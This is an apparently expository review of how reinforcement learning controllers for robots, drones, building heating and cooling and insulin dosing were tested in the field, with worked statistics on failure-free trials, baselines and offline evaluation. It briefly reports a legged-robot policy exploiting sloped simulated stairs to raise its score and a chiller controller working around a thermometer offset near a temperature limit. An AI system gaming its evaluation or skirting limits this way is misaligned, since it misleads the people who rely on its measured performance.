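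The team drove the robot by joystick for five minutes without a failure. Given the same commands, the learned controller had an average speed error of 0.14 metres per second, against 0.23 for the best existing controller. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions tested, but the team had first relaxed a limit on joint speed to improve the success rate, so the perfect score describes only the final version. The policies also ran unmodified for more than three months while the team added about two kilograms of equipment and replaced a motor unit with one whose spring was three times as stiff. The opposite happened with OpenAI's block policy, so sensitivity to hardware evidently varies a great deal between robots and tasks.

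These policies walked without seeing the ground ahead. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) added a map of it, made from cameras or laser scans. The team first trained a "teacher" policy with exact data on the simulated terrain, then a "student" that copied the teacher's actions using a noisy map. The map was badly offset in 30 per cent of training runs and almost useless in another 10 per cent, so the student learned when to rely on feedback from its legs instead. An early simulator made the fronts of stairs slightly sloped, and training produced a policy that exploited the slope and did badly on real stairs. The flaw had improved the policy's score in simulation, so only a test on real stairs was likely to reveal it. The team rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes with vertical sides.

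Miki and colleagues tested the policy in three quite different ways:

- **Steps of fixed height.** The robot made ten attempts at each height. It reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the blind policy began to fail at 20.
- **A mountain path.** The robot walked a 2.2-kilometre loop in the Swiss Alps in 78 minutes, about the time a hiking guide suggests for people, without falling. The team stopped it only to reattach a shoe and change batteries.
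- **An underground contest.** Four robots covered more than 1,700 metres of tunnels, caves and urban passages without a fall in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which their team won.

The contest is the most convincing of the three, because its organisers chose the course. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the controller could handle all three kinds of terrain without a supervisor choosing its gait. But Miki and colleagues describe a dangerous weakness. At a cliff edge, the robot cannot see the ground below, so the policy acts as if the surface continues and may walk the robot off.

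Miki and colleagues listed high ledges as another limitation. The following year, *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) reported a robot that climbed onto a platform 90 centimetres high. A second learned policy chose between skills such as walking and climbing. Miki and colleagues had also noted that Spot, a four-legged robot sold by Boston Dynamics, needed a special mode for stairs. In 2024 Boston Dynamics added reinforcement learning to Spot's walking software. The learned policy only adjusts the settings of a model-predictive controller, which still works out how to move the legs. This design is cautious because engineers can keep using what they know about the older controller.

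### Learning on real arms

Google avoided the sim-to-real gap by training on real robots. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had seven robot arms pick objects out of bins for several weeks, collecting more than 580,000 attempts with about 1,000 different objects. The policy used a single camera image to choose how to move the gripper. A neural network estimated how likely each movement was to lead to a successful grasp. The program scored 64 random movements with this network, kept the six highest-scoring, generated 64 more that resembled those six, and used the best. The reward was 1 if the gripper was holding something above a certain height at the end of the attempt, with a small penalty for every step taken.

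The finished policy picked up 96 per cent of objects it had never seen before. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) reports that a policy trained only on recorded attempts succeeded 86 per cent of the time. A small amount of live practice, another 28,000 grasps in which the policy experienced the results of its own choices, raised this to 96 per cent. Offline learning worked far better here than anybody could show for sepsis, partly because the team could let the policy pick things up and count its successes instead of estimating them from records.

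A human teacher can greatly reduce the practice a robot needs. In HIL-SERL, a method that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2024, a person watches the arm and takes over when it is about to go wrong. The program learns from these corrections as well as from its own attempts. The researchers reported near-perfect success on assembly tasks, such as fitting parts to a computer motherboard, after one to two and a half hours of training per task. That is short enough for a factory to train a policy on the part it will handle. However, a policy trained at one workbench will not have been trained on other lighting, worn fixtures or a new batch of parts. A score is evidence of unattended operation only if nobody helps during the test.

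### Racing against champions

The drone Swift gave reinforcement learning a much more public test in June 2022, when it raced three human champions through a course of gates in an aircraft hangar near Zurich (University of Zurich, *Drone race*). The humans had a week to practise on the track (Scimex, *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*). *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how Swift judged its speed and position from its own sensors. Its developers trained the policy in simulation and used data from real flights to make up for what the simulator missed.

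Swift won 15 of the 25 races, according to Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game*. Its best lap was half a second faster than the best human lap. The lap time is strong evidence of speed, but the race record is less decisive, because a contestant with an even chance in every race would win at least 15 of 25 about one time in five. Still, the races show that a learned policy could compete with champions on a real track.

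The track also suited the method because the task was fixed and practice was plentiful, conditions that Gazi and colleagues associate with such successes. The human pilots adapted better than Swift, according to a summary from NEDO, a Japanese public research agency. Swift could not cope with conditions that differed from its training, such as overly strong lighting.

### What a run without failures can show

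Several of these tests ended with no failures at all. There is a simple way to calculate how much reassurance this gives. Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

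p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 trials without a failure, a policy's true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3 per cent.

A warehouse arm that picks up an item every six seconds makes 9,600 picks in a sixteen-hour day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 2,500 |
| 100 | 3% | about 280 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 29 |
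| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3 |

For ten trials the table uses the exact formula, because the shortcut gives 30 per cent. A research team may need a day to set up and score a hundred trials, which equal ten minutes of this arm's work. To show that the arm fails less than once a day, the developers would need 28,800 trials without a failure, or three full days of production.

The same reasoning works for distance. ANYmal covered about 3.9 kilometres without a fall across its mountain walk and underground contest, so the upper bound is 3 ÷ 3.9, or roughly 0.8 falls per kilometre. At that rate, a robot patrolling five kilometres a day would fall about four times a day. ANYmal's true fall rate was probably much lower, and the terrain was harder than most factory floors, but these two outings alone are not enough to prove a lower rate.

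Real tests usually justify even less confidence than the formula implies. Ten attempts at one wooden step, with the same robot on the same afternoon, are not ten independent samples of the stairs it will climb in service. OpenAI's ten cube trials all used the same scramble. The formula also holds only if the policy and the machine stay the same, so the count should start again after a retraining or a significant repair. Few development teams can repeat the tests that often, so the early months of service often provide better evidence than the laboratory, provided somebody counts the failures.

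### Fair comparisons and simulator rankings

Developers often need to know only which of two policies is better, and a well-designed comparison takes fewer trials. In a *paired* trial, both policies are tested on the same objects in the same positions, so neither gets easier cases. Suppose each policy attempts the same 20 arrangements. Both succeed in 12, both fail in 3, policy A alone succeeds in 4, and policy B alone succeeds in 1. A has 16 successes to B's 13, but only the five arrangements where their results differ help show which is better. If the policies were equally good, those five would split four to one or more unevenly, in either direction, more than a third of the time.

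Blinding evaluators removes a source of error, because a person who knows which policy is running may place an awkward object more kindly or count a doubtful grasp as a success. In RoboArena, a scheme that several universities began in 2025, evaluators at different institutions choose their own tasks and compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which. Most of the policies tested this way learn mainly by imitating people, but the method works equally well for reinforcement learning. But it only ranks policies, so the best one may still fail too often to use.

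Simulated trials are so much cheaper than trials on real robots that developers would like to use them to rank policies. Akkaya and colleagues published enough results to check how well this worked for the block task. They gave each policy 500 simulated trials and ten real ones.

| Policy | Mean targets in simulation | Mean targets on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, run again | 33.8 | 4.0 |
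| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, under 1 day | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, larger scale | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic ranges, largest scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The five policies with automatic ranges come in the same order in both columns. The policy with ranges set by hand beat the 14-day policy in simulation but reached only a fifth as many targets on the real hand. This is probably because the simulated test used the ranges set by hand, on which this policy had trained for two weeks. A simulator can therefore rank versions of one method quite well but still give a misleading comparison of different methods, especially if one of them trained on the test conditions. Even where the order is right, the simulated differences do not match the real ones. The last two policies differ by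 4 per cent in simulation and by a factor of two in reality.

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, propose training policies to be easier to assess. Their method rewards a policy both for performing well and for behaving so that its results in a few test scenarios predict its results elsewhere. They prove that, if the predictor stays fixed, putting more weight on predictability can never raise the policy's expected return and may lower it. Training the predictor together with the policy reduced the drop in return in their experiments, which used computer games and simulated bodies. It remains to be seen whether the predictions would hold on a real robot.

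### When failures are cheap

Developers have a good reply to calculations about rare failures: most robot failures do little harm. An arm that misses an item can try again. Akkaya and colleagues saw their robot hand turn the wrong face of the cube, turn it back and continue. When ANYmal failed to climb a step of up to 30.5 centimetres, it had usually sidestepped the step rather than fallen. Where a failure could hurt somebody, safeguards of the kind covered by robot safety standards, such as a fence or a limit on force, work whatever the policy does.

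Retrying can greatly reduce the number of items a robot fails to pick up. At QT-Opt's success rate of 96 per cent, the warehouse arm would miss 384 of its 9,600 daily grasps. If every attempt had the same independent 4 per cent chance of failure, the arm would fail three times in a row on only 0.04³ of items, or fewer than one a day. On this view, a failure rate that sounds unacceptable adds only a few seconds per miss, and it is sensible to install the robot and improve it with the data it collects.

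But retries are seldom independent. If 1 per cent of the items are too slippery or too flat for the gripper, the arm will fail on those 96 items every day however often it tries, and somebody will have to remove them. The relevant number is how often a person has to intervene, which the success rate per grasp does not measure. Retrying also requires the robot to detect that it has failed. A missed grasp is obvious, but a connector pushed only partly into its socket may go unnoticed until the finished product stops working.

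Other failures damage the robot or whatever it is handling. OpenAI's team could tolerate broken joints because repairing the hand was part of the research, but a factory would lose production each time a joint broke. Guards help less once a robot works among people, because a robot that has to walk through an occupied building cannot be fenced off. If many robots run the same policy, they can share a fault, and a bad software update may stop them all at once. Almost every part of the developers' reply fails in the case of ANYmal at a cliff edge, because the policy cannot detect the danger from its map and a robot that has stepped off cannot try again.

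## 2018 to 2026: field trials in ordinary buildings

A heating controller has to run for weeks before anybody can judge it, because a building's energy use depends on the weather and on how many people are inside, whereas a robotics team can run a hundred trials in a day. Mistakes in an ordinary building usually do little harm, so owners can hand over control early and measure the building's energy use with a meter. To calculate the savings, researchers must also estimate how much energy the building would have used under the old controller over the same weeks, which is much harder. They have done this in quite different ways, and some of the savings they report depend heavily on the method.

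### An office, a conference room and 32 houses

In *Practical implementation and evaluation of deep reinforcement learning control*, Zhang and Lam (2018) let a learned policy run the radiant heating of a working office for three months. They first built a physics-based model of the heating system, calibrated it with measurements from the building and trained the policy on it. In the office, the policy cut heating demand by 16.6 to 18.2 per cent compared with the old control rules. In a follow-up paper, *Whole building energy model for HVAC optimal control*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2019) reported the reduction as 16.7 per cent "with more than 95% probability". Occupants could report their comfort through a phone app, but few did, so the trial is better evidence about energy than about comfort.

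A saving can be highly probable even when the old rules were easy to beat. In *Gnu-RL*, Chen, Cai and Bergés (2020) compared several controllers in a simulation of the same office. The existing controller heated the office day and night. They thought this made the comparison unfair, so they added a version that ran only during occupied hours.

| Controller, in simulation | Heating demand (existing controller = 100) | Occupants predicted to be dissatisfied |
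|---|---|---|
| Existing controller, day and night | 100 | 9.5% |
| Zhang and Lam's policy | 85 | 11.7% |
| Existing controller, occupied hours only | 82 | 9.7% |
| Gnu-RL | 79 | 9.6% |

In simulation, turning the heating off when the office was empty saved more energy than Zhang and Lam's policy did and left fewer people uncomfortable. This suggests that a timer could have achieved much of the saving in the real office too. Chen and colleagues claim that Gnu-RL used 6.6 per cent less energy than Zhang and Lam's policy, but it used only about 3 per cent less than the timer.

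Chen and colleagues then ran Gnu-RL in a 20-square-metre conference room from 5 to 25 June 2019. Gnu-RL is a predictive controller with a simple model of the room. Before the trial, it adjusted the model until its choices resembled those in the old controller's records. Once it controlled the airflow, it updated the model every night to improve its reward. The room needed 82.8 kilowatt-hours of cooling, 16.7 per cent less than the estimated 99.4 under the old controller. The temperature also stayed closer to its target, with a typical error of 1°F instead of more than 2°F.

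The estimate of 99.4 kilowatt-hours came from the room's records for June 2017 and June 2018, adjusted for the weather and the length of the trial. The room needed 169.4 kilowatt-hours in June 2017 and 130.7 in June 2018, although 2018 was warmer. If those totals cover the whole month, scaling them to three weeks without adjusting for weather gives about 119 and 91. The saving would then be 30 per cent against 2017 and less than 10 per cent against 2018. Something other than outdoor temperature, perhaps the number of meetings, evidently changed the room's demand by more than the policy appeared to save.

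The old controller followed a fixed schedule from 6 am to 10 pm, while Gnu-RL had access to the room's bookings and a sensor that counted people. Some of the saving may have come from data on when the room was empty, which a simple rule could also have used.

Running both controllers at the same time allows a comparison that doesn't rely on data from earlier years. Kazmi, Mehmood and colleagues (2018), in *Gigawatt-hour Scale Savings on a Budget of Zero*, did this for hot water in 32 Dutch houses, all with the same type of heat pump and 200-litre tank. They randomly assigned 19 houses to learned control and 13 to the usual rule, which reheats the tank when a sensor halfway up falls below a set temperature. The learned controller predicted how much usable hot water remained and when the household would want it, so it could often wait longer before reheating. The houses with learned control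 used about 20 per cent less energy for hot water, which the team extrapolated to roughly 200 kilowatt-hours per house a year.

However, the main comparison used only ten houses with similar hot-water use, because households varied so much. Selecting houses after the random split loses some of the protection of randomisation. Matching them by litres could also introduce a bias, since the learned controller let its tanks get cooler. If cold water enters at 10°C, for example, heating a litre to 50°C adds 11 per cent less heat than heating it to 55°C, so a house could look more efficient partly because it delivered less heat. The team got similar results when they repeated the comparison over three to four weeks, which makes a chance result less likely but would not remove such a bias.

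In five of the houses with learned control, an extra sensor at the tank's outlet showed that the water there never fell below the team's comfort limit of 45°C. A backup controller forced a reheat whenever the stored hot water ran too low, and often intervened in houses that used little water. The comfort results therefore describe the policy and its backup together. The team also kept the fortnightly heating to 65°C that controls legionella, a bacterium that can cause a fatal lung infection.

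### Why most of the evidence is still simulated

In 2022 Luo and colleagues listed these three projects as notable exceptions in a field where researchers mostly tested controllers only in simulation. *From Data to Valves* (2026) still describes a decade of simulation results and few real deployments. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues reported knowing of only 43 days of peer-reviewed field tests of learned heating and cooling control in homes. One Swiss trial, published in 2025, accounts for 30 of those days, and three other studies lasted three to five days each. The total does not include Kazmi and colleagues' hot-water systems. Commercial buildings have had more trials than homes.

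Researchers rely on simulators partly because learning is slow. According to Chen and colleagues, Zhang and Lam's method needed 47.5 years of simulated operation to match the existing controller. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) calls training directly on a real building "inefficient, dangerous and impractical". But building a good simulator also takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a physics-based model of a medium-sized building requires engineers to specify 2,500 values.

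Open simulators let many researchers share this cost. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018) released one for data-centre cooling, in which a learned policy did 22 per cent better than the built-in controller. Another is the Smart Buildings Control Suite. *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently* (Goldfeder, Kachappilly and Lipson, 2025) tested two standard learning algorithms on one of its buildings, because the suite's first release had included few performance results. With shared simulators, researchers can compare algorithms under identical conditions, but they cannot tell how much a particular owner would save.

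Recent field trials have used stronger comparisons. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes one by Silvestri and colleagues, in a building heated and cooled through its own structure. In simulation, their policy controlled the temperature as well as an ideal predictive controller but used 29 per cent more energy. In the building, over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68 per cent over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The field result is impressive, but it does not contradict the simulated one, because the rule-based controller was a much weaker baseline than the ideal predictive controller.

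Mulayim and colleagues tested predictive control and reinforcement learning in the same occupied house in Indiana, for one month each. Both controllers adjusted the thermostat of a heat pump, and the team compared their weather-corrected energy use with that of a constant setting. Predictive control saved 18.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9), and reinforcement learning saved 20.9 per cent (2.6 to 38.3). Both methods probably saved energy, but the intervals overlap too much to show which saved more. The reinforcement learning controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, so some of its savings probably came from providing less heat.

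The team planned to use Gnu-RL but found it unworkable in the house and had to modify it. They estimate that installing the modified version in another house would take about six days, compared with nine for predictive control. If that is right, reinforcement learning's main advantage in homes may be easier installation, much as Liu had suggested for commercial buildings 20 years earlier. Mulayim and colleagues also describe a comparison in a commercial test building, where reinforcement learning saved 48 per cent and a form of predictive control saved just over 50 per cent. The controllers there often failed because of communication errors rather than faults in the algorithms, and few simulators include such errors.

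*From Data to Valves* describes a learned policy that controls the chilled-water valves in a building's air-handling equipment. A separate model estimates what would have happened without the policy, so the policy can run all the time instead of alternating with the old controller. The measured saving is only as accurate as that estimate.

### Alternating days and matching conditions

Luo and colleagues alternated BCOOLER with Trane's rules every day for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on Mondays only every other week, and neither got more than its share of quiet weekends. They discarded data from the two hours after each switch, then compared the controllers within bands of similar outside temperature and cooling load.

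To see why the bands matter, suppose there are only two, with the following average power use (all numbers are invented).

| | Old rules | New policy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool hours, light load | 200 kW | 170 kW | 15% |
| Hot hours, heavy load | 500 kW | 475 kW | 5% |

Each controller runs for 1,000 hours, but by chance the old rules get 300 cool hours and 700 hot ones, while the new policy gets 700 cool and 300 hot. The old rules then average 410 kW and the new policy 261.5 kW, so a simple comparison shows a saving of 36 per cent, more than twice the saving in either band. If the split is reversed, the old rules average 290 kW and the new policy 383.5 kW, so the new policy appears to use 32 per cent more energy even though it saves energy in both bands. With either split, comparing within bands gives savings of 15 per cent in cool hours and 5 per cent in hot hours. The two bands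 account for equal amounts of time, so the time-weighted average saving is 10 per cent.

Luo and colleagues also weighted their bands by time, but they do not make clear whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts. If they averaged percentages, as in this example, the result differs slightly from the saving on the electricity bill, because the plant uses more energy in hot hours. With equal time in each band, the invented policy would save 55 kW out of every 700, or about 8 per cent. BCOOLER also did best in cool weather and under light loads, so averaging percentages would have made its saving look somewhat larger than it was.

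The savings were about 9 per cent at the university and 13 per cent at the complex. Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals, which would have been useful because each controller ran for only about 45 days at each site. The baseline, which Trane had tuned beforehand, was much more demanding than the one in Zhang and Lam's office. The owner of an average plant might therefore save more, but could get part of that larger saving just by having the rules tuned.

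The savings are also more credible because some of them have a physical explanation. Cooling towers cool the water that carries heat away from the chillers. Making this water colder takes more fan power but reduces the power the chillers need. Trane's rules kept the water at a fixed target temperature, whereas BCOOLER adjusted the target to the conditions and usually set it lower, which coincided with lower total power use.

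A thermometer inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the master thermometer on the shared pipe. The plant's limit of 45°F applied to the master, so BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F and kept the master reading at 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as another improvement, but it is harder to judge. It was an improvement if the chiller's thermometer was wrong. If the master thermometer was wrong, the building was getting water 2°F above the limit, and BCOOLER's record of staying within its limits would not have shown it.

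### A model that ignored the controls

BCOOLER could save energy only if its networks learned what each setting did. At first they ignored the settings, because Trane's rules had hardly varied them and were *deterministic*, always taking the same action in the same situation.

Suppose a rule runs one pump when the load is below 400 tons and two when it is above. The records show higher energy use at higher loads, but they can't show how much of the increase comes from the second pump. A network can predict energy use in these records very well from the load alone. Such a network would predict the same energy use at 500 tons for one pump as for two, so the controller would have no basis for choosing between them. Testing the network on held-back records would not reveal the fault, because those records follow the same rule.

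Chen and colleagues fitted a model to predict temperatures in their simulated office. Its typical error was only 0.15°C, but the controller that used it consistently supplied too little heat. Before the conference-room trial, they could check only how closely Gnu-RL copied the old controller. It copied well but still overshot its targets at first. They concluded that researchers needed better ways to evaluate a policy before giving it control of a building.

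Luo and colleagues developed tests based on the *unit tests* that programmers use to check small pieces of software. They first used engineers' knowledge and the plant's history to work out how the plant should respond to a change. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. Each test changed one action in a recorded situation, such as by raising or lowering a chiller's 42°F target by half a degree, and compared the predicted response with the expected one.

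The team eventually had a few dozen such relationships and too many automatically generated tests to inspect one by one. They therefore combined the tests into a single score:

score = average over relationships of [average over situations of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ scale]

Dividing errors by the scale allows temperatures, flows and energy use to be combined in one score. Suppose that turning off a chiller should save 60 kW and the scale is 50 kW. A network that ignores the action predicts no change and gets an error of 1.2, while a network that predicts a saving of 50 kW gets 0.2. This score was the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

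The tests also showed which fixes worked. The team cut the networks' inputs from 176 plant readings to 50 and divided each network into parts so that each prediction used only the relevant inputs. Some of these changes increased the ordinary prediction error, but the team accepted this because the networks now responded to the actions. The networks still could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use until the team trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which varied the settings much more.

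The score is a sensible check, but it mainly measures whether a network agrees with the engineers. A network that had learned a real effect unknown to them would get a worse score. The team also took some of the expected responses from the old controller's records, which vary too little to reveal every effect. Each test changes only one action, but BCOOLER made some of its savings by balancing several. The team chose the scale for energy use by hand, and a different choice could have changed which model they deployed. Because they never ran two models side by side in the plant, they could not check whether a better score led to larger savings.

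### Why the records could not score a new policy

Importance sampling, the reweighting method used on the sepsis records, would not have solved this problem. A deterministic controller's records contain only one action for each situation. If the new policy always chooses a different action, every weight is zero and the weighted estimate is zero divided by zero.

Softening the policy, as the AI Clinician's developers did, gives a misleading estimate. Suppose the new policy takes the old controller's action 1 per cent of the time in every situation. Each recorded decision then has a weight of 0.01. Equal weights cancel out in the weighted estimate, so the new policy gets exactly the old controller's average score. The effective sample size is also as high as possible, equal to the total number of records, although the records contain nothing about the actions the new policy would take the other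 99 per cent of the time. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which is 0.01 here but should be about 1 when the records cover the new policy's choices.

BCOOLER's own records varied more, but it made 288 decisions a day. Another policy with an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing with each decision would match all 288 about once in 2.6 million days.

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator. They suggested that later teams could at least use simulated plants, such as those from Chervonyi and colleagues, to catch obvious mistakes in a new model.

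### Changes during the trials

At one site, BCOOLER's measured energy saving grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that it learned from more data, that software fixes helped, or that autumn weather gave it more room to save energy. They had no time to test the components separately, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from learning. A better fixed rule for the cooling towers might have achieved part of the saving.

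The software that passed BCOOLER's actions to the equipment also changed several times, and BCOOLER retrained every day. The savings of 9 and 13 per cent therefore came from a series of versions, supervised by engineers who were still fixing them. An owner who installed the last version might save more, or might save less once the engineers left.

Luo and colleagues hoped that the changeable weather between seasons would make the results more general, and it did expose BCOOLER to a wide range of temperatures. But the average saving depends on how long the weather stayed in each temperature range, so a trial that included a full summer would probably have found a smaller percentage saving.

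The team and Trane also rewrote some of the constraints after the trials began. Some had barred BCOOLER from actions that it would have chosen and that Trane's rules already took, so relaxing them was fair. However, the team also changed limits on temperatures and other readings after seeing that both controllers were breaking them. The finding that BCOOLER stayed within its limits about as often as Trane's rules did therefore depends partly on limits revised during the trials. Publishing the results before and after each revision would have shown whether the changes affected that finding.

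The team saved little work by doing without a detailed physical model, because they still had to define 83 constraints, establish dozens of expected responses, and find sensors that were stuck or used the wrong units. They left one slow decision, the number of chillers to run, to hand-written rules. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* proposes learning such decisions too, with a separate policy for each time scale.

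A checklist of data faults from the first site made preparing the data at the second much quicker, so some of the work carries over. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that wide use would require far less engineering per building. Facility managers also expected BCOOLER to perform as well as the old rules within a few weeks, when it would have collected only several thousand data points of its own.

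## 2018 to 2026: insulin dosing from virtual patients to randomised trials

Insulin dosing involves two control problems. In type 1 diabetes, a pump can change its dose every few minutes, day and night, so nobody can approve each change. In type 2 diabetes, patients who need insulin usually inject it one to a few times a day, so a hospital doctor can review the doses every morning. A pump policy therefore has to run in closed-loop control, whereas an injection policy can stay in advisory mode. Researchers have tested most pump policies only on virtual patients, but a computer system for adjusting injections has been through a randomised trial.

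Trials of both kinds usually report *time in range*, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dl. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. The measure treats all readings outside the range alike, so it can hide the more dangerous ones, such as low glucose. For example, if one controller keeps a patient in range for 75 per cent of the day, above it for 24 per cent and below it for 1 per cent, and a second keeps the patient in range for 78 per cent, above it for 17 per cent and below it for 5 per cent, the second has the better time in range but leaves the patient with low glucose for 72 minutes a day instead of about 14. Careful trial reports therefore give the time below 70 mg/dl and below 54 mg/dl separately.

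### Pump policies on virtual patients

Most automated pumps are *hybrid* systems, which adjust the background dose themselves but need the user to announce each meal. Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues explain in *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* (2024) that the meal dose, or *bolus*, depends on the carbohydrates eaten and on the patient's carbohydrate ratio and correction factor. For example, a person might need one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and another for every 50 mg/dl of glucose above target. Before a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, with glucose 100 mg/dl above target, the bolus would be eight units. People forget to announce meals or misjudge the carbohydrates in them, and a pump that waits for glucose to rise delivers the insulin late.

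In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox and colleagues (2020) trained policies to infer meals instead of being told about them. They believed theirs was the first deep reinforcement learning method to control glucose as well as a person could without meal announcements. But they relied on simulated patients because, as *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, a program that starts by trying doses to see what happens cannot be trained in a clinic.

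Offline learning avoids that problem in principle. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, tested three offline methods on the 30 virtual patients of the UVA/Padova simulator. They report better control with no increase in low-glucose events. The policies also coped with wrong meal doses, irregular mealtimes and false readings caused by lying on the sensor. Unlike the sepsis researchers, they could test the finished policies by running them, though only in simulation. The experiment does not show whether a policy trained on real patients' records, with their gaps and unrecorded snacks, would perform as well.

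Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, used eight weeks of real records from 12 pump users to set up a simulated environment. There they trained a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the return from each of a few possible doses, such as 0.5, 1 or 1.5 units, so that the program can choose the best. Nobody received its doses. Training lasted ten episodes of 1,000 to 2,000 steps, or five to ten weeks of simulated time at five minutes a step. The researchers plan to run at least 300 episodes next.

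The network's time in range was 64 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for a second network. But the second network only forecasts glucose, so this does not compare two controllers. The abstract gives a mean glucose of 80.06 mg/dl, but in the body of the paper this figure is a single simulated reading taken an hour after a meal and a dose. Taku and colleagues call this reading healthy. They also write that rapid-acting insulin peaks 90 to 120 minutes after the dose, so the simulated patient could well be below 70 mg/dl soon after the reading.

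The confidence intervals are no more informative. The team calculated them from a sample of two networks, and the interval for the average size of the forecasting error runs from −32 to 46 mg/dl, although the size of an error cannot be negative. Taku and colleagues concede that two models are too few, yet still conclude that the network "demonstrated its effectiveness". The study shows that such a network can be trained on this kind of data, but it provides very little evidence on whether its doses would be safe.

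### What runs the pumps people wear

Emerson and colleagues write that hybrid systems typically use simple control algorithms. The review *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* describes reinforcement learning as an emerging research tool rather than an established part of automated insulin delivery.

The word "adaptive" causes confusion because a pump can adapt without reinforcement learning. A model-predictive controller might re-estimate its user's insulin needs every week and put the new estimate into the same equations. This updates its model of the user, but it does not use a reward to learn which doses work best.

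An insulin system can also use a neural network without using reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AIDANET (Automated Insulin Delivery Adaptive NETwork), the University of Virginia's research system. Six adults used a version with a neural network in place of its model-predictive controller. The network gave almost the same doses as the original algorithm, with 99 per cent of its small automatic doses within about 0.03 units of the original's. Its advantage was that it needed only 11 kilobytes of storage, so it could eventually run inside a pump.

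Automated insulin delivery as a whole has much better evidence than any reinforcement learning policy. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas)* reports a randomised trial designed to confirm earlier findings that automated delivery improves glucose control. Thirty-six adults spent 12 days with a model-predictive controller and 12 days with an ordinary pump and sensor, living at home without remote monitoring. Median time in range was 69 per cent with the controller and 61 per cent without it, while time below 70 mg/dl was 1.6 per cent with the controller and 3.5 per cent without it. These results support the algorithm tested in the trial, but not a new policy that controls the same pump.

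### Reinforcement learning reaches people with type 1 diabetes

The University of Virginia has also proposed a reinforcement learning policy for closed-loop use in people, but in a limited role. Its fully automated systems don't wait for the user to announce a meal, and a *priming bolus* lets them start the meal dose early. *Evaluation of The Postprandial Impact of Automated Priming Bolus* (2022) is the protocol for the university's earlier planned trial, which added an automatic priming bolus to model-predictive control. The newer version trains the priming system with reinforcement learning, while AIDANET controls the rest of the dosing.

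UVA (2025) announced a three-week trial of this version in 16 adults. Participants would use standard AIDANET at home for a week, then both versions in supervised 18-hour sessions, and finally the new version at home with remote monitoring. Half would start the supervised sessions with the standard version and half with the new one. Computer simulation again helped to secure the FDA's permission for the trial, but this permission did not cover sale. *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, listed the trial as still recruiting in May 2025 and due to finish that July. The announcement and the registry entry are evidence that a regulator accepted the risk of a supervised test, but they contain no glucose results.

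*Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) tested a decision support system for people with type 1 diabetes. Fatty meals require extra insulin and exercise after a meal requires less, but the right adjustment differs from person to person. According to a trial listing on Syfrah, participants injected their insulin and used a phone app to calculate each dose, and the system updated their dosing settings every week. The trial lasted about four months and had no control group. Reinforcement learning has thus affected the insulin that real people take, but changing an app's settings once a week gives it far less control than running a pump would.

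### RL-DITR: a model of the patient, then a dose

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account for type 2 diabetes. Its system, RL-DITR, learned from the records of 12,981 patients who received insulin in two Shanghai hospitals between 2013 and 2021. The team divided each day into seven periods, before and after each meal and at bedtime.

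The first part of the system is a patient model, which serves the same purpose as a physics engine in robotics. It condenses a patient's history into a list of numbers, then predicts how those numbers and the patient's glucose will change after a given dose. Its average error when predicting up to a day ahead was 2.13 mmol/l (38 mg/dl), so a patient predicted to be at a comfortable 100 mg/dl could really be at 62.

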